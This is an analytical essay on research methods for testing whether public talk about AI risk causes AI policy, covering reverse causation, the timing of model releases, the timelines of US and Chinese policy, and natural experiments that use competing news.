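Heavy coverage has a total effect of three clauses, two through complaints and one direct. If half a clause of that direct effect came through parents' worry, a single regression that included worry would give a direct effect of only half a clause.

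This simple version assumes that a complaint has the same effect whether coverage is light or heavy. If it doesn't, the first regression needs a term for the interaction between complaints and coverage.

This method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the event and the policy. That assumption usually fails, which is also why lobbying is hard to hold fixed. For example, an attorney general who already wants a chatbot law might both advertise a complaints line and lobby for the bill. The first step would wrongly attribute some of the attorney general's influence to complaints. If the resulting estimate were 1.5 clauses per 100 complaints instead of one, the subtraction would leave −1 in both groups of states, and the estimated direct effect would be zero.

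The June 2026 jailbreak would raise the same problem. The administration's hostility to Anthropic could have made officials more willing both to treat the jailbreak as an emergency and to restrict the company, and no dataset records that hostility. The method also needs many comparable cases, so it suits state legislatures much better than a single federal decision.

### Why release dates are not random

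Because a model release happens on one day, a researcher can compare policy activity in the weeks before and after it. But the release isn't a true natural experiment, because the developer chooses the day, writes the warnings that go with it and decides who hears first.

By 7 April, many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and the company was already talking to officials. In a comparison of policy activity before and after that date, the "before" period would therefore include people who already knew about the model. The announcement also combined news of the model's abilities, a warning about them and an offer to help governments, so a jump in policy activity afterwards could be a response to any of the three.

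Later dates were not independent of policy either. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The shared date may be a coincidence, but researchers can't assume it is. According to a source close to Anthropic quoted by Axios, the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and officials did not object. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the administration's request.

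Since then, policy has partly determined when and how companies release models, which is reverse causation. Sacks praised the 30-day limit because developers could comply without delaying their releases, which implies that the 90-day version would have delayed them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict models if they don't follow the order's voluntary path.

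Events whose dates the developer did not choose, such as a leak or an outsider's discovery of a flaw, are more useful. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak on their own schedule, and Jassy's call with the White House was already scheduled, so the exact day officials heard about it was close to random. The fact that they heard at all was less random, because Jassy chose to raise it and other companies were calling too.

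A researcher who still wants to use release dates can check whether officials' meetings, draft bills or lobbying increased shortly before each release. If they did, people in government probably knew about the release in advance, and the comparison should start from the first private briefing. Companies rarely publish that date, but officials' calendars and emails may show it.

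## Finding out whether policymakers and executives started the talk

The company that built a model, or officials who learn about it before the public does, can start the public discussion of it. A study that treats this discussion as the cause of a policy may then have cause and effect reversed.

### Four ways for policy to come before the talk

A policy, or the intention to make one, can produce AI risk talk by at least four routes:

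- *Briefing*: A minister decides to found an agency, and aides describe the danger to reporters before the announcement.
- *Indexing*: Reporters cover the opinions that officials are already debating and largely ignore the rest.
- *Warnings with a request attached*: An executive describes a danger while seeking a particular rule, often because legislators are already writing one.
- *Justification*: A government publishes arguments for a decision it has already taken.

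Justification is the easiest to deal with, because it comes after the official act and a researcher can exclude it by date. Briefing is harder because the articles appear before the announcement, and only a record of the private decision would show that they came after it.

The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed the idea of indexing in 1990, after studying how the *New York Times* covered US funding for rebels in Nicaragua. Critical opinions in the paper rose and fell with opposition in Congress. If AI news works the same way, researchers could warn about a danger for years and get little coverage until senators began to argue about a bill. Coverage would then rise shortly before the bill advanced, and the senators would have caused both.

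AI news has also followed what companies do and announce. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60 percent of news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities. A count of news articles about AI is therefore a poor measure of what independent people are saying. Most of the research Nielsen cites predates ChatGPT and found largely positive coverage, so it doesn't show that companies were the source of the warnings.

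### The Senate testimony and the extinction statement of May 2023

Two of the best-known warnings by AI executives came two weeks apart, in the middle of a busy period for policy:

- 8 March 2023: A Senate committee held a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI.
- 13 April: Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that he was preparing a framework for AI rules.
- 16 May: Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He warned that the technology could go badly wrong and proposed an agency to license the most capable models.
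- 24 May: Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. All three chief executives signed it.
- 13 September: Ursula von der Leyen repeated its words in a speech to the European Parliament.

Altman's testimony can't explain why the subcommittee held the hearing where he testified, or why Schumer had begun work a month earlier. The extinction statement can't have introduced Sunak to the subject, because he had discussed it with the three chief executives six days before.

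The dates can't show whether either warning changed what came later. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Their proposal resembles Altman's idea, but Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, had also called for an agency, and the senators may have wanted one before they chose their witnesses. Their staff's notes from April would be better evidence than anything said at the hearing.

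It is also unclear whether the extinction statement counts as executives' talk. Kayser-Bril attributes it to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the signatories also included academics such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers.

### Strategy and sincere belief

Critics think the executives use their warnings to manage regulation. Kayser-Bril compares them with tobacco executives, who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In this account, AI executives draw attention to future harm instead. Some signed the March 2023 call for a pause, but none of them paused. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar case about the warnings of September 2026. It argues that a choice between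 apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while the executives get very rich.

The terms the companies obtained that month fit this reading. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the accord they signed at the White House on 29 September recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. But the terms may only reflect what the administration was willing to ask for, so they are weak evidence of why the executives had issued warnings.

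People inside the companies say that the fear is real. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the posts in which Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an admission that would make poor marketing. Neither man is a chief executive, though, and outsiders can't check what executives say in private.

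Older statements are better evidence on this point. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The next month he called for governments to regulate it. At the time, he had no AI product to protect and no major AI law was pending.

Both readings can be true of the same person. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wants governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

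For someone studying cause and effect, the speaker's sincerity matters less than the timing. If an executive sincerely fears extinction but says so because a committee invited him, policy caused his talk. A cynic who invents a danger before any official has thought of it could be an independent cause of the law that follows. I would therefore not try to code sincerity. A researcher can record which rules were pending when the executive spoke, what he asked for and who would have borne the burden. Warnings that cluster around bills and ask for rules that mainly burden competitors suggest strategy, as does lobbying by the same firms against the strict rules they call for. Voluntary sacrifices by a company, such as Anthropic's pause of November 2026, are evidence against a strategic motive.

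### China's announcement and the essay in *Qiushi*

On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up AI legislation. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI might threaten human survival. Judged by these two dates alone, the essay looks like a justification for a decision already taken. Someone who began the timeline in September, when the Anthropic researchers' warnings reached China, could conclude instead that American talk produced Chinese policy.

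A longer list of dates undermines both stories.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | A state newspaper reports that China intends to accelerate AI legislation |
| 17 July | Xi Jinping speaks at the World AI Conference and calls for greater awareness of risk |
| 31 July | The planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promises faster progress on the AI Law |
| 10 September | Chinese media relay the Anthropic researchers' warnings |
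| 16 September | A state newspaper reports that the minister of state security wants a system to control AI risks |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, announces faster legislation and safety standards |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* publishes the essay |
| 27 November | The journal's website publishes an extract |

The first entry comes from China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), and the promise of 31 July comes from *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a report of the briefing by the technology site 钛媒体. The American warnings came in September, so they can't have started the push for a law. The push began before July, since China's cabinet had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plan in 2023. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing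 for some of the same risks when the warnings drew attention there.

The warnings could still have affected the timing or content of the November announcement. According to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, Wang promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system and said that developers should disclose incidents and flaws. The short reports of the July briefing don't mention these details. The autumn's events might explain the difference, or Wang may have had more time to speak.

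His own explanation, as quoted in 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), was that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year. The news site itself added the warnings of Silicon Valley leaders when it asked why China was acting now. A careless coder could record the site's explanation as the government's.

The official act was modest, as the planning agency was repeating and expanding a promise from three months earlier. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an article in the financial press, noted on 4 November that China still had no unified national law on AI.

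The essay is also a poor match for the announcement, because it is about international governance. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) takes Xi's July speech as its guide to what should be done and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had already opened in Shanghai. It does justify decisions already taken, but mainly these international ones rather than the domestic law. Its most striking passage warns that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraint. To find out whether September's events prompted that passage, a researcher could search *Qiushi* and officials' speeches from before September for the same language. If the language appears there, September's American warnings did not introduce it. Otherwise, both the warnings and the incidents remain possible causes.

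### How policy that ignores talk can appear to follow it

Suppose that talk responds to policy and that policy takes no notice of talk. Both are measured as distances from their averages:

> talk = 0.5 × policy + u
>
> policy = 0 × talk + v

Here u is everything else that affects talk, and v is everything else that affects policy. They are unrelated, and each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The slope from a regression of policy on talk equals the covariance of policy and talk (a measure of how much they move together) divided by the variance of talk.

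1. Policy is just v, so its variance is 1.
2. Talk is 0.5v + u, so its variance is 0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25.
3. The covariance of talk and policy is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because v is the only thing they share.
4. The slope is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4.

The regression therefore estimates the effect of each extra unit of talk at 0.4 units of policy, when the true effect is zero. Economists call this *simultaneity bias*.

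More data or a better-fitting model would not reveal the error, because the data could look the same if talk really did drive policy.

| | Policy drives talk | Talk drives policy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of talk on policy | 0 | 0.4 |
| Effect of policy on talk | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance of u | 1 | 1.25 |
| Variance of v | 1 | 0.8 |
| Variance of talk | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Variance of policy | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

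A regression uses only the last three rows, which are the same in each world. Distinguishing the worlds requires information from outside the data, such as who spoke first and why.

If b is the effect of talk on policy and c is the effect of policy on talk, the general result is:

> slope = (b × variance of u + c × variance of v) / (variance of u + c² × variance of v)

With c = 0.5 and both variances at 1, a true effect of −0.5 gives a slope of zero, so talk that weakened policy, perhaps by provoking opponents, would appear to have no effect. If talk doesn't affect policy but varies a lot for reasons unrelated to policy, so that the variance of u is 4, the false slope falls from 0.4 to about 0.12. Researchers can therefore reduce the bias by studying talk that has little to do with what officials are planning.

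### Schiff's study of Congress and the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the public's attention to AI led that of the US Congress. He used three sets of data from January 2017 to December 2019:

- 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, as a measure of public attention
- 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, out of about 1.1 million that they sent
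- 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence

He then used keyword lists to find three frames, or ways of presenting the subject. The *innovation* frame covers economic growth and business, the *ethics* frame covers harms and values such as bias, privacy and safety, and the *competition* frame covers rivalry with China and military power. One message could have several frames. Schiff checked the lists by hand on 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional tweets, and they scored between 0.81 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

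The share of Congress's AI tweets that used an ethics frame rose quickly from almost none to about half, while the share among the public's rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Legislators' interest in ethics therefore doesn't seem to have come from a similar surge among people tweeting about AI.

In the main analysis, Schiff regressed one group's weekly message total on another's, using an ARIMA model for the errors. The model accounts for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last, which could otherwise make two unrelated series look connected. The table shows how much one group's messages changed, as a share of their weekly average, when the other group's rose by one standard deviation (a typical weekly swing). By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

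| Frame | Congress, when the public tweets more | p-value | Public, when Congress tweets more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | +22.4% | 0.003 | +2.4% | 0.002 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +1.7% | 0.042 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +2.8% | 0.161 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +1.4% | 0.694 |

Schiff concluded that public attention to AI leads Congress's attention, but only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side. Increases in *Times* coverage were also associated with 13 percent more AI tweets from Congress, and increases in those tweets were associated with 8.5 percent more coverage.

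I think the table is weaker evidence about who led than it looks. The regressions compare messages sent in the same week, and the p-values are nearly the same in both directions, as one would expect if each pair of results describes the same correlation. The percentages differ so much largely because Congress averaged fewer than seven AI tweets a week, while the public averaged more than 31,000, so a typical swing in Congress's count was much larger relative to its average.

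A second method, vector autoregression (VAR), predicts each series from the recent past of all three. In this analysis, the public's attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress's accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's. But the usual way of calculating these shares credits any same-week movement to whichever group the researcher places first. When Schiff tested models in which the public could influence Congress only one, two or three weeks later, the effects were small and insignificant. The two groups paid attention in the same weeks, perhaps because both were reacting to the same events. Schiff warns that the regressions leave out such events and can't safely support causal claims.

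The ethics row is the most relevant to AI risk talk because that frame's keywords include "safe", "harm" and "threat". It shows no significant effect, but Congress posted only about two such tweets a week, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The study's outcome is also what legislators tweeted, which is very different from holding a hearing or passing a law.

An earlier study by Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019) covered 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive groups had a modest influence. People who tweet with #AI are an attentive group, so the two results may be compatible.

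Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT, when extinction was a marginal subject in Washington, so they can't settle arguments about the talk of 2023 or 2026. Newer research, such as Cheung's study of the United Kingdom and Kajava and colleagues' work on EU documents, examines how people framed AI but doesn't test who led whom week by week. There appears to be no comparable time-series study of the years since ChatGPT. Repeating Schiff's analysis with daily data and a separate frame for loss of control would be useful.

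### Why "came first" does not mean "caused"

Talk *Granger-causes* policy if past talk and past policy together predict policy better than past policy alone. The economist Clive Granger introduced this definition in 1969. The name is misleading because the test shows whether talk helps predict policy, not whether talk causes policy.

Suppose a minister decides on 1 March to introduce an AI bill. Her aides brief reporters a week later, newspapers run many articles about the danger until the end of the month, and she introduces the bill on 1 April. If ministers often work this way, articles will predict bills well and pass Granger's test, even though the ministers would have introduced the bills without any articles.

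News coverage can come before a policy response without prompting it, because reporters can act faster than committees. When an AI agent breaks into a government website, reporters write about it the next day, but a committee may need six weeks to arrange a hearing. The articles come first even if the committee learned of the break-in directly from the agency.

Policy can also come before the talk that caused it, if policymakers anticipate the talk. A governor who expects a damaging report on chatbots next month may sign a bill this month to avoid the criticism. The test would suggest that the bill led to the talk, even though the governor signed it because of the expected report.

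Failing the test also proves little. If legislators respond to a warning within two days, weekly data will put the warning and the response in the same week, so talk from earlier weeks won't predict the response even though the warning caused it. The order of events is most useful for ruling out causal claims. Talk that began after officials had privately decided to act can't have caused that decision, unless the officials anticipated the talk.

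### Separating independent talk from the rest

A researcher can reduce the risk of reverse causation in four steps.

1. *Trace each item to its first source.* Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a Guangming Online post of 10 September that reproduced a Global Times report, which relayed an Axios article about three Anthropic researchers. A simple count would find three warnings in three outlets, all of them originating with the same researchers. Similarly, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), the web extract of 27 November, repeats the *Qiushi* essay's passage on human survival word for word. Repeats are worth counting as a measure of reach, but they are not new warnings.

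2. *Split the first sources into official, corporate and independent.* The researcher should write the rules for hard cases before seeing any results. Coxon had just left Anthropic and Hubinger had not. The extinction statement had both executives and professors among its signatories, and some advocacy groups take money from AI companies. Where a case could go either way, the researcher should run the analysis both ways.

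3. *Date the first private policy step.* This might be an instruction to the lawyers who draft bills, an invitation to a witness or an entry in an official's calendar. Later talk can still have changed the contents or the speed of the policy, so it belongs in a separate analysis of those outcomes.

4. *Rerun the analysis on independent talk only.* In the two-equation example, suppose that the part of talk that responds to policy all comes from officials and companies, and that the independent part is u. A regression of policy on independent talk then gives the correct answer of zero. If independent speakers also respond to policy, but with a strength of only 0.1, the regression gives 0.1 / 1.01, or about 0.1. That is still wrong, but much less so than 0.4.

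If talk by officials predicts policy and independent talk doesn't, reverse causation becomes more likely, though legislators may just listen more to other officials than to independent speakers.

The procedure can't show whether Altman's warnings influenced senators, because it excludes those warnings, and talk by powerful people may well be the kind that matters most. It also leaves fewer items to analyse, which widens the margin of error. In the Chinese case, the third step might leave almost nothing, since officials had planned a law for at least three years before the essay appeared.

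Dropping officials' repeats of other people's warnings can remove part of the warnings' real effect. A professor's warning may reach legislators only after a minister quotes it, as Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. The minister's speech is then a mediator, and the analysis shouldn't hold it fixed.

Splitting talk by source also doesn't control for confounders such as the release of GPT-4, which could have prompted both a professor's warning and a hearing.

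## Using competing news as a natural experiment

Researchers can control only for confounders they have data on. They can get around this limit by finding an event that changes how much coverage a warning receives but is unrelated to the warning itself and to what officials already plan. A plane crash on the same evening might be such an event. If officials do less about warnings that coincided with a crash than about similar warnings from evenings with little other news, the coverage probably influenced them.

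Statisticians call such a source of variation an *instrument*. An instrument for AI risk talk must change the amount of talk, be unrelated to the other causes of policy, and affect policy only through the talk. The last condition, called the *exclusion restriction*, is usually the hardest to defend.

### Disasters that competed with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. The US ambassador did not declare the storm a disaster, so its victims received no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered it, the ambassador declared a disaster, and relief followed.

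Two storms can differ in many ways, so Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. They measured whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief, which it did for 19 percent of the disasters. The main networks' evening news covered about 10 percent.

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than those that did not. But severe disasters attract both news coverage and relief. When Eisensee and Strömberg controlled for the numbers of people killed and affected, the gap shrank to between 13 and 16 points. This estimate could still be too high, since those numbers don't capture everything about severity. Officials may also alert reporters to disasters they already want to help with, which is reverse causation.

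To avoid these problems, they used two instruments:

- *The Olympics*: whether the days after the disaster fell during one of 18 Olympic Games. The networks ran an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day during the Games.
- *News pressure*: the minutes that a typical broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The average was just under 8 minutes. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes.

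Storms and busy news both follow the seasons, so Eisensee and Strömberg controlled for the calendar month, as well as the year, the country and the type of disaster. With these controls, neither instrument was related to how many people a disaster had killed or affected.

### Dividing one effect by the other

The estimate comes from two regressions and a division.

1. *Find the effect of busy news on coverage.* Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 points. An extra 2.4 minutes, or two standard deviations, lowered it by about 4 points.
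2. *Find the effect of busy news on relief.* Each extra minute lowered the chance of relief by 1.19 points, so 2.4 minutes lowered it by about 3 points.
3. *Divide the effect on relief by the effect on coverage.* 1.19 / 1.63 = 0.73.

For every 100 disasters, busy news kept about four from being covered and about three from receiving relief. If busy news reduced relief only by reducing coverage, then about three of the four disasters that lost coverage also lost relief as a result. For those four, coverage therefore raised the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points.

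The same division works for the Olympics.

| Instrument | Effect on coverage | Effect on relief | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more minute of news pressure | −1.63 points | −1.19 points | 0.73 |
| Olympics, full exposure | −10.8 points | −12.3 points | 1.14 |

News coverage cannot raise a probability by 114 percentage points. The margins of error are wide, so the estimate could easily be this high by chance. It could also mean that the Olympics reduced relief in some way other than by displacing news coverage, for example by distracting officials. Eisensee and Strömberg's formal test found no significant conflict between the two instruments, but with such wide margins it could detect only a large one.

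With both instruments and controls for severity, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of about 25. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 18 points to well over 100. This is good evidence that coverage affected relief, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Why the result applies only to marginal stories

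The instruments gave a larger estimate than the simple comparison, which seems odd because the simple comparison should already have overstated the effect. The likely explanation is that the two methods measure the effect for different disasters.

The simple comparison averages over all disasters, while the instruments provide information only about those the networks would cover on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A catastrophe such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would make the news and receive relief whatever else happened, and a small landslide would get neither. An estimate that applies only to the cases an instrument can change is called a *local effect*.

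Relief was also most uncertain for moderately newsworthy disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg predicted each disaster's chance of coverage from its severity, type, place and date. About 10 percent of disasters with a predicted chance below 10 percent received relief, compared with 80 percent of those with a chance above 90 percent. Coverage could most easily change the relief decision for disasters between these extremes.

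An AI version of the study would therefore measure the effect of middling warnings, such as a think tank's report that gets on the news in a slow week. The extinction statement of May 2023 would probably have made headlines on almost any day, and a technical paper on a minor flaw would rarely reach television. A large effect from middling warnings would not show that the extinction statement had one, so competing news can't settle the arguments people most often have.

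### Designing an AI version

No published study appears to use competing news to estimate the effect of AI risk talk on policy. The nearest studies measure opinions rather than government action. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) used a survey experiment to test how coverage influences people's views on regulating AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk was 70 percent afterwards, but people who attend such an event are not typical voters.

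An AI version could look like this:

| Part of the design | Disaster study | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A natural disaster | A report, warning or incident, dated by the day it became public |
| Instrument | The Olympics and news pressure over 40 days | News pressure over three days, leaving out stories about AI |
| Coverage | Any mention on the evening news, up to 40 days afterwards | Any mention in a fixed list of outlets within a week |
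| Outcome | Whether the US gave relief | Whether a legislator or agency acted on the subject, for example with a formal letter, a hearing or a bill |
| Outcome window | No fixed limit | From day 8 to day 60 |

The instrument covers only three days because most stories are brief; 85 percent of the disasters that made the news did so on a single day. The researcher should fix all of these windows before looking at outcomes, since trying several and reporting the best would produce false findings.

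The list of units must not come from the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database in October 2025, but the database relies on news coverage, so an incident that went unreported because of a plane crash may never enter it. If every incident on the list has had coverage, the first regression can't show that busy news reduces coverage.

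Reporting delays are another problem. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days among 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles. News pressure on the day of a crash is irrelevant if reporters learn of the crash five months later. A better list would include everything of a given kind, whether or not the press covered it. Examples are the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles, or every report that a chosen set of research groups published.

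The researcher also needs data to measure news pressure. Eisensee and Strömberg used the Vanderbilt Television News Archive, which stopped writing summaries of weekday newscasts on CBS, NBC and Fox News in 2014. Transcripts from the GDELT Television Explorer, which begin in 2009, could replace those summaries.

### When people choose a busy day

The comparison assumes that items published on busy news days are like those published on quiet days, and that policy would have been the same on both without the coverage. These assumptions may fail even when the competing news is an unplanned event such as an earthquake, because people choose when to publish reports and issue executive orders.

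On 11 September 2001, a British government adviser, Jo Moore, suggested in a memo that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) tests whether US presidents behave similarly by comparing the dates of executive orders signed between 1979 and 2016 with news pressure on the surrounding days. When the next day's news pressure was five minutes higher, presidents were 2.3 percentage points more likely to sign an order, from a base of 10 percent.

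The pattern appeared only under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled Congress and were likely to attack the order. It was strongest for orders on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. Presidents seem to have timed orders around the next day's news because that was when Congress's reactions appeared and coverage became more negative.

The increase in orders also appeared only around predictable news, such as sport and campaign events. Earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings raised news pressure too, but presidents were no more likely to sign orders around them. This supports the idea that presidents planned the dates. If a hidden factor had made both news and orders more common, orders would probably have increased around surprise events too.

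If a president prefers to sign executive orders on busy news days, that timing can hide an effect of AI risk talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that busy news makes a warning 4 percentage points less likely to get coverage, and that the lost coverage makes an order 3 points less likely. The correct ratio of the second change to the first is 3 / 4, or 0.75. If the president's preference for busy days also makes an order 2 points more likely, the chance of an order falls by only 1 point and the ratio drops to 0.25.

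A long outcome window reduces this problem, because an order that shifts by a few days usually still falls inside the window. But the problem may grow. Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so from January 2027 President Trump will face divided government, the condition under which earlier presidents timed their orders.

Officials don't always prefer to act when the public is distracted. *Newsworthy Attacks*, a conference abstract by Chmel and Tyagi, reports that major news events in the United States made American drone strikes in Pakistan less likely, while major events in Pakistan made them 6.5 percent more likely the next day. One possible reason is that American leaders wanted attention at home for successful strikes. A researcher therefore can't assume that strategic timing always biases an estimate in the same direction.

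AI companies and campaigners also choose when to publish. A company might disclose an embarrassing incident during the Olympics, while a campaign group might save its best report for a quiet week. Busy days would then have more of the companies' bad news and fewer of the strongest warnings. To check for this, the researcher could have people who don't know the publication dates score how serious each item is, then compare the scores on busy and quiet days.

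A stronger remedy is to use only *unpredictable* competing news. The Olympics, though the safer instrument for studying disasters, is the worse one for AI reports because publishers know the dates years ahead and can schedule around them.

### When busy news helps donors

The exclusion restriction fails if competing news changes policy without changing AI risk talk, as it might if officials are too busy to respond. Eisensee and Strömberg thought this unlikely for disaster relief. They got similar estimates after removing the third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year, although the smaller sample made them less precise. The link between the Olympics and relief also remained when they removed the politically contentious Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984.

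*Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) gives more reason to worry. It examines how House members voted on 1,525 bills around the time of 200 US natural disasters. For each vote, it records which side's interest groups had given the member more money, and how much more.

When a disaster struck, the evening news cut its usual nine or so minutes of politics coverage by about 0.6 minutes for about three days. Members with more money at stake also became more likely to vote with their donors. The estimated link between money and votes rose from 0.020 to about 0.055 on the day of the disaster and 0.045 the day after. It rose even among members from unaffected states, so local damage can't explain the increase.

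Kaplan and colleagues also considered whether party leaders might have moved sensitive votes to the days after disasters. They found no burst of votes on those days, and the bills voted on then did not involve more donor money or interest groups than usual. Removing bills that might concern emergencies made little difference. Members became more likely to vote the way their donors wanted, whether that was for or against a bill. An emergency clause that made a bill more attractive to everyone would not have moved members in both directions. The study doesn't show that money bought the votes, because members may already have agreed with their donors and felt freer to vote that way when fewer people were watching.

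This could seriously mislead a study of AI policy. Suppose a hurricane hits just before the House votes on an AI safety bill, and most members have received more money from the bill's opponents than from its supporters. A warning about AI published that morning gets no coverage, and the bill fails. The researcher would attribute the failure to the warning's lack of coverage, but the bill could have failed because the hurricane drew attention away from the vote.

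The researcher can reduce this risk in two ways. The first is to exclude official acts in the first week. The effect Kaplan and colleagues found had begun to fade by the day after the disaster, so the AI version's outcome window starts on day 8. The second is to run the same analysis on bills that have nothing to do with AI. If busy news affects their outcomes just as much, the result for AI bills is not evidence that AI risk talk in particular matters.

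Neither remedy fully solves the problem. On the day of a hurricane, a member may promise a donor to oppose a bill, but not vote on it until a month later.

### When AI is the top story

The design also assumes that busy news reduces coverage of AI warnings and never increases it. This assumption is less plausible for AI in 2026 than it was for foreign storms.

In September 2026, the competing news was often about AI. If news pressure includes AI stories, it will be high on days when warnings about AI dominate the broadcast, and the instrument will partly measure the talk it is supposed to shift. Djourelova and Durante had the same problem with stories about executive orders, so they removed those stories from the measure and rescaled the rest to the full length of the broadcast.

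In an invented example, a broadcast has 20 minutes of news and leads with an 8-minute story about AI. The next three stories take 3, 2 and 2 minutes.

- With the AI story, the top three take 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 minutes.
- Without it, the top three take 7 of the remaining 12 minutes.
- Rescaled to a full broadcast, this is 7 × 20 / 12 ≈ 11.7 minutes.

Leaving out the AI story without rescaling would give 7 minutes, which would make a day full of AI news look quiet.

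Rescaling doesn't deal with the possibility that covering one AI story makes coverage of another more likely. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, although the two had expected reporters to tire of disasters. Editors may treat AI warnings the same way. A war could also raise coverage of a report on AI weapons while lowering coverage of a report on chatbots, so researchers should leave out items connected to the day's main story.

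A half-hour broadcast has to drop one story to make room for another, but a website can publish both. In Djourelova and Durante's data, five more minutes of news pressure cut the television time given to executive orders by 75 percent. Competing news probably has no similar effect on the number of online articles. Readers' time is still limited, so page views or searches would probably be a better measure of online attention than article counts.

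If legislators and their staff now learn of most AI warnings from social media, television news pressure might hardly change what they see. A researcher can test this before collecting any policy outcomes by running the first regression, of coverage on news pressure. If competing news has little effect on coverage, there is no point in continuing.

### How many cases the design needs

Suppose that officials respond to 20 percent of warnings released on quiet days and 17 percent of those released on busy days. This 3-point gap is about the size of the effect on disaster relief. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of warnings needed in each group is approximately:

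> 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) / (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,600

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. A standard correction for small samples raises the number of warnings needed to about 2,700 per group, or 5,400 in all, which is close to the number of disasters Eisensee and Strömberg had. If the gap were half as large, the researcher would need about four times as many warnings.

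Officials would respond to about 1,000 of 5,400 warnings. An outcome that occurs only a few times a year is therefore far too rare to study with this method.

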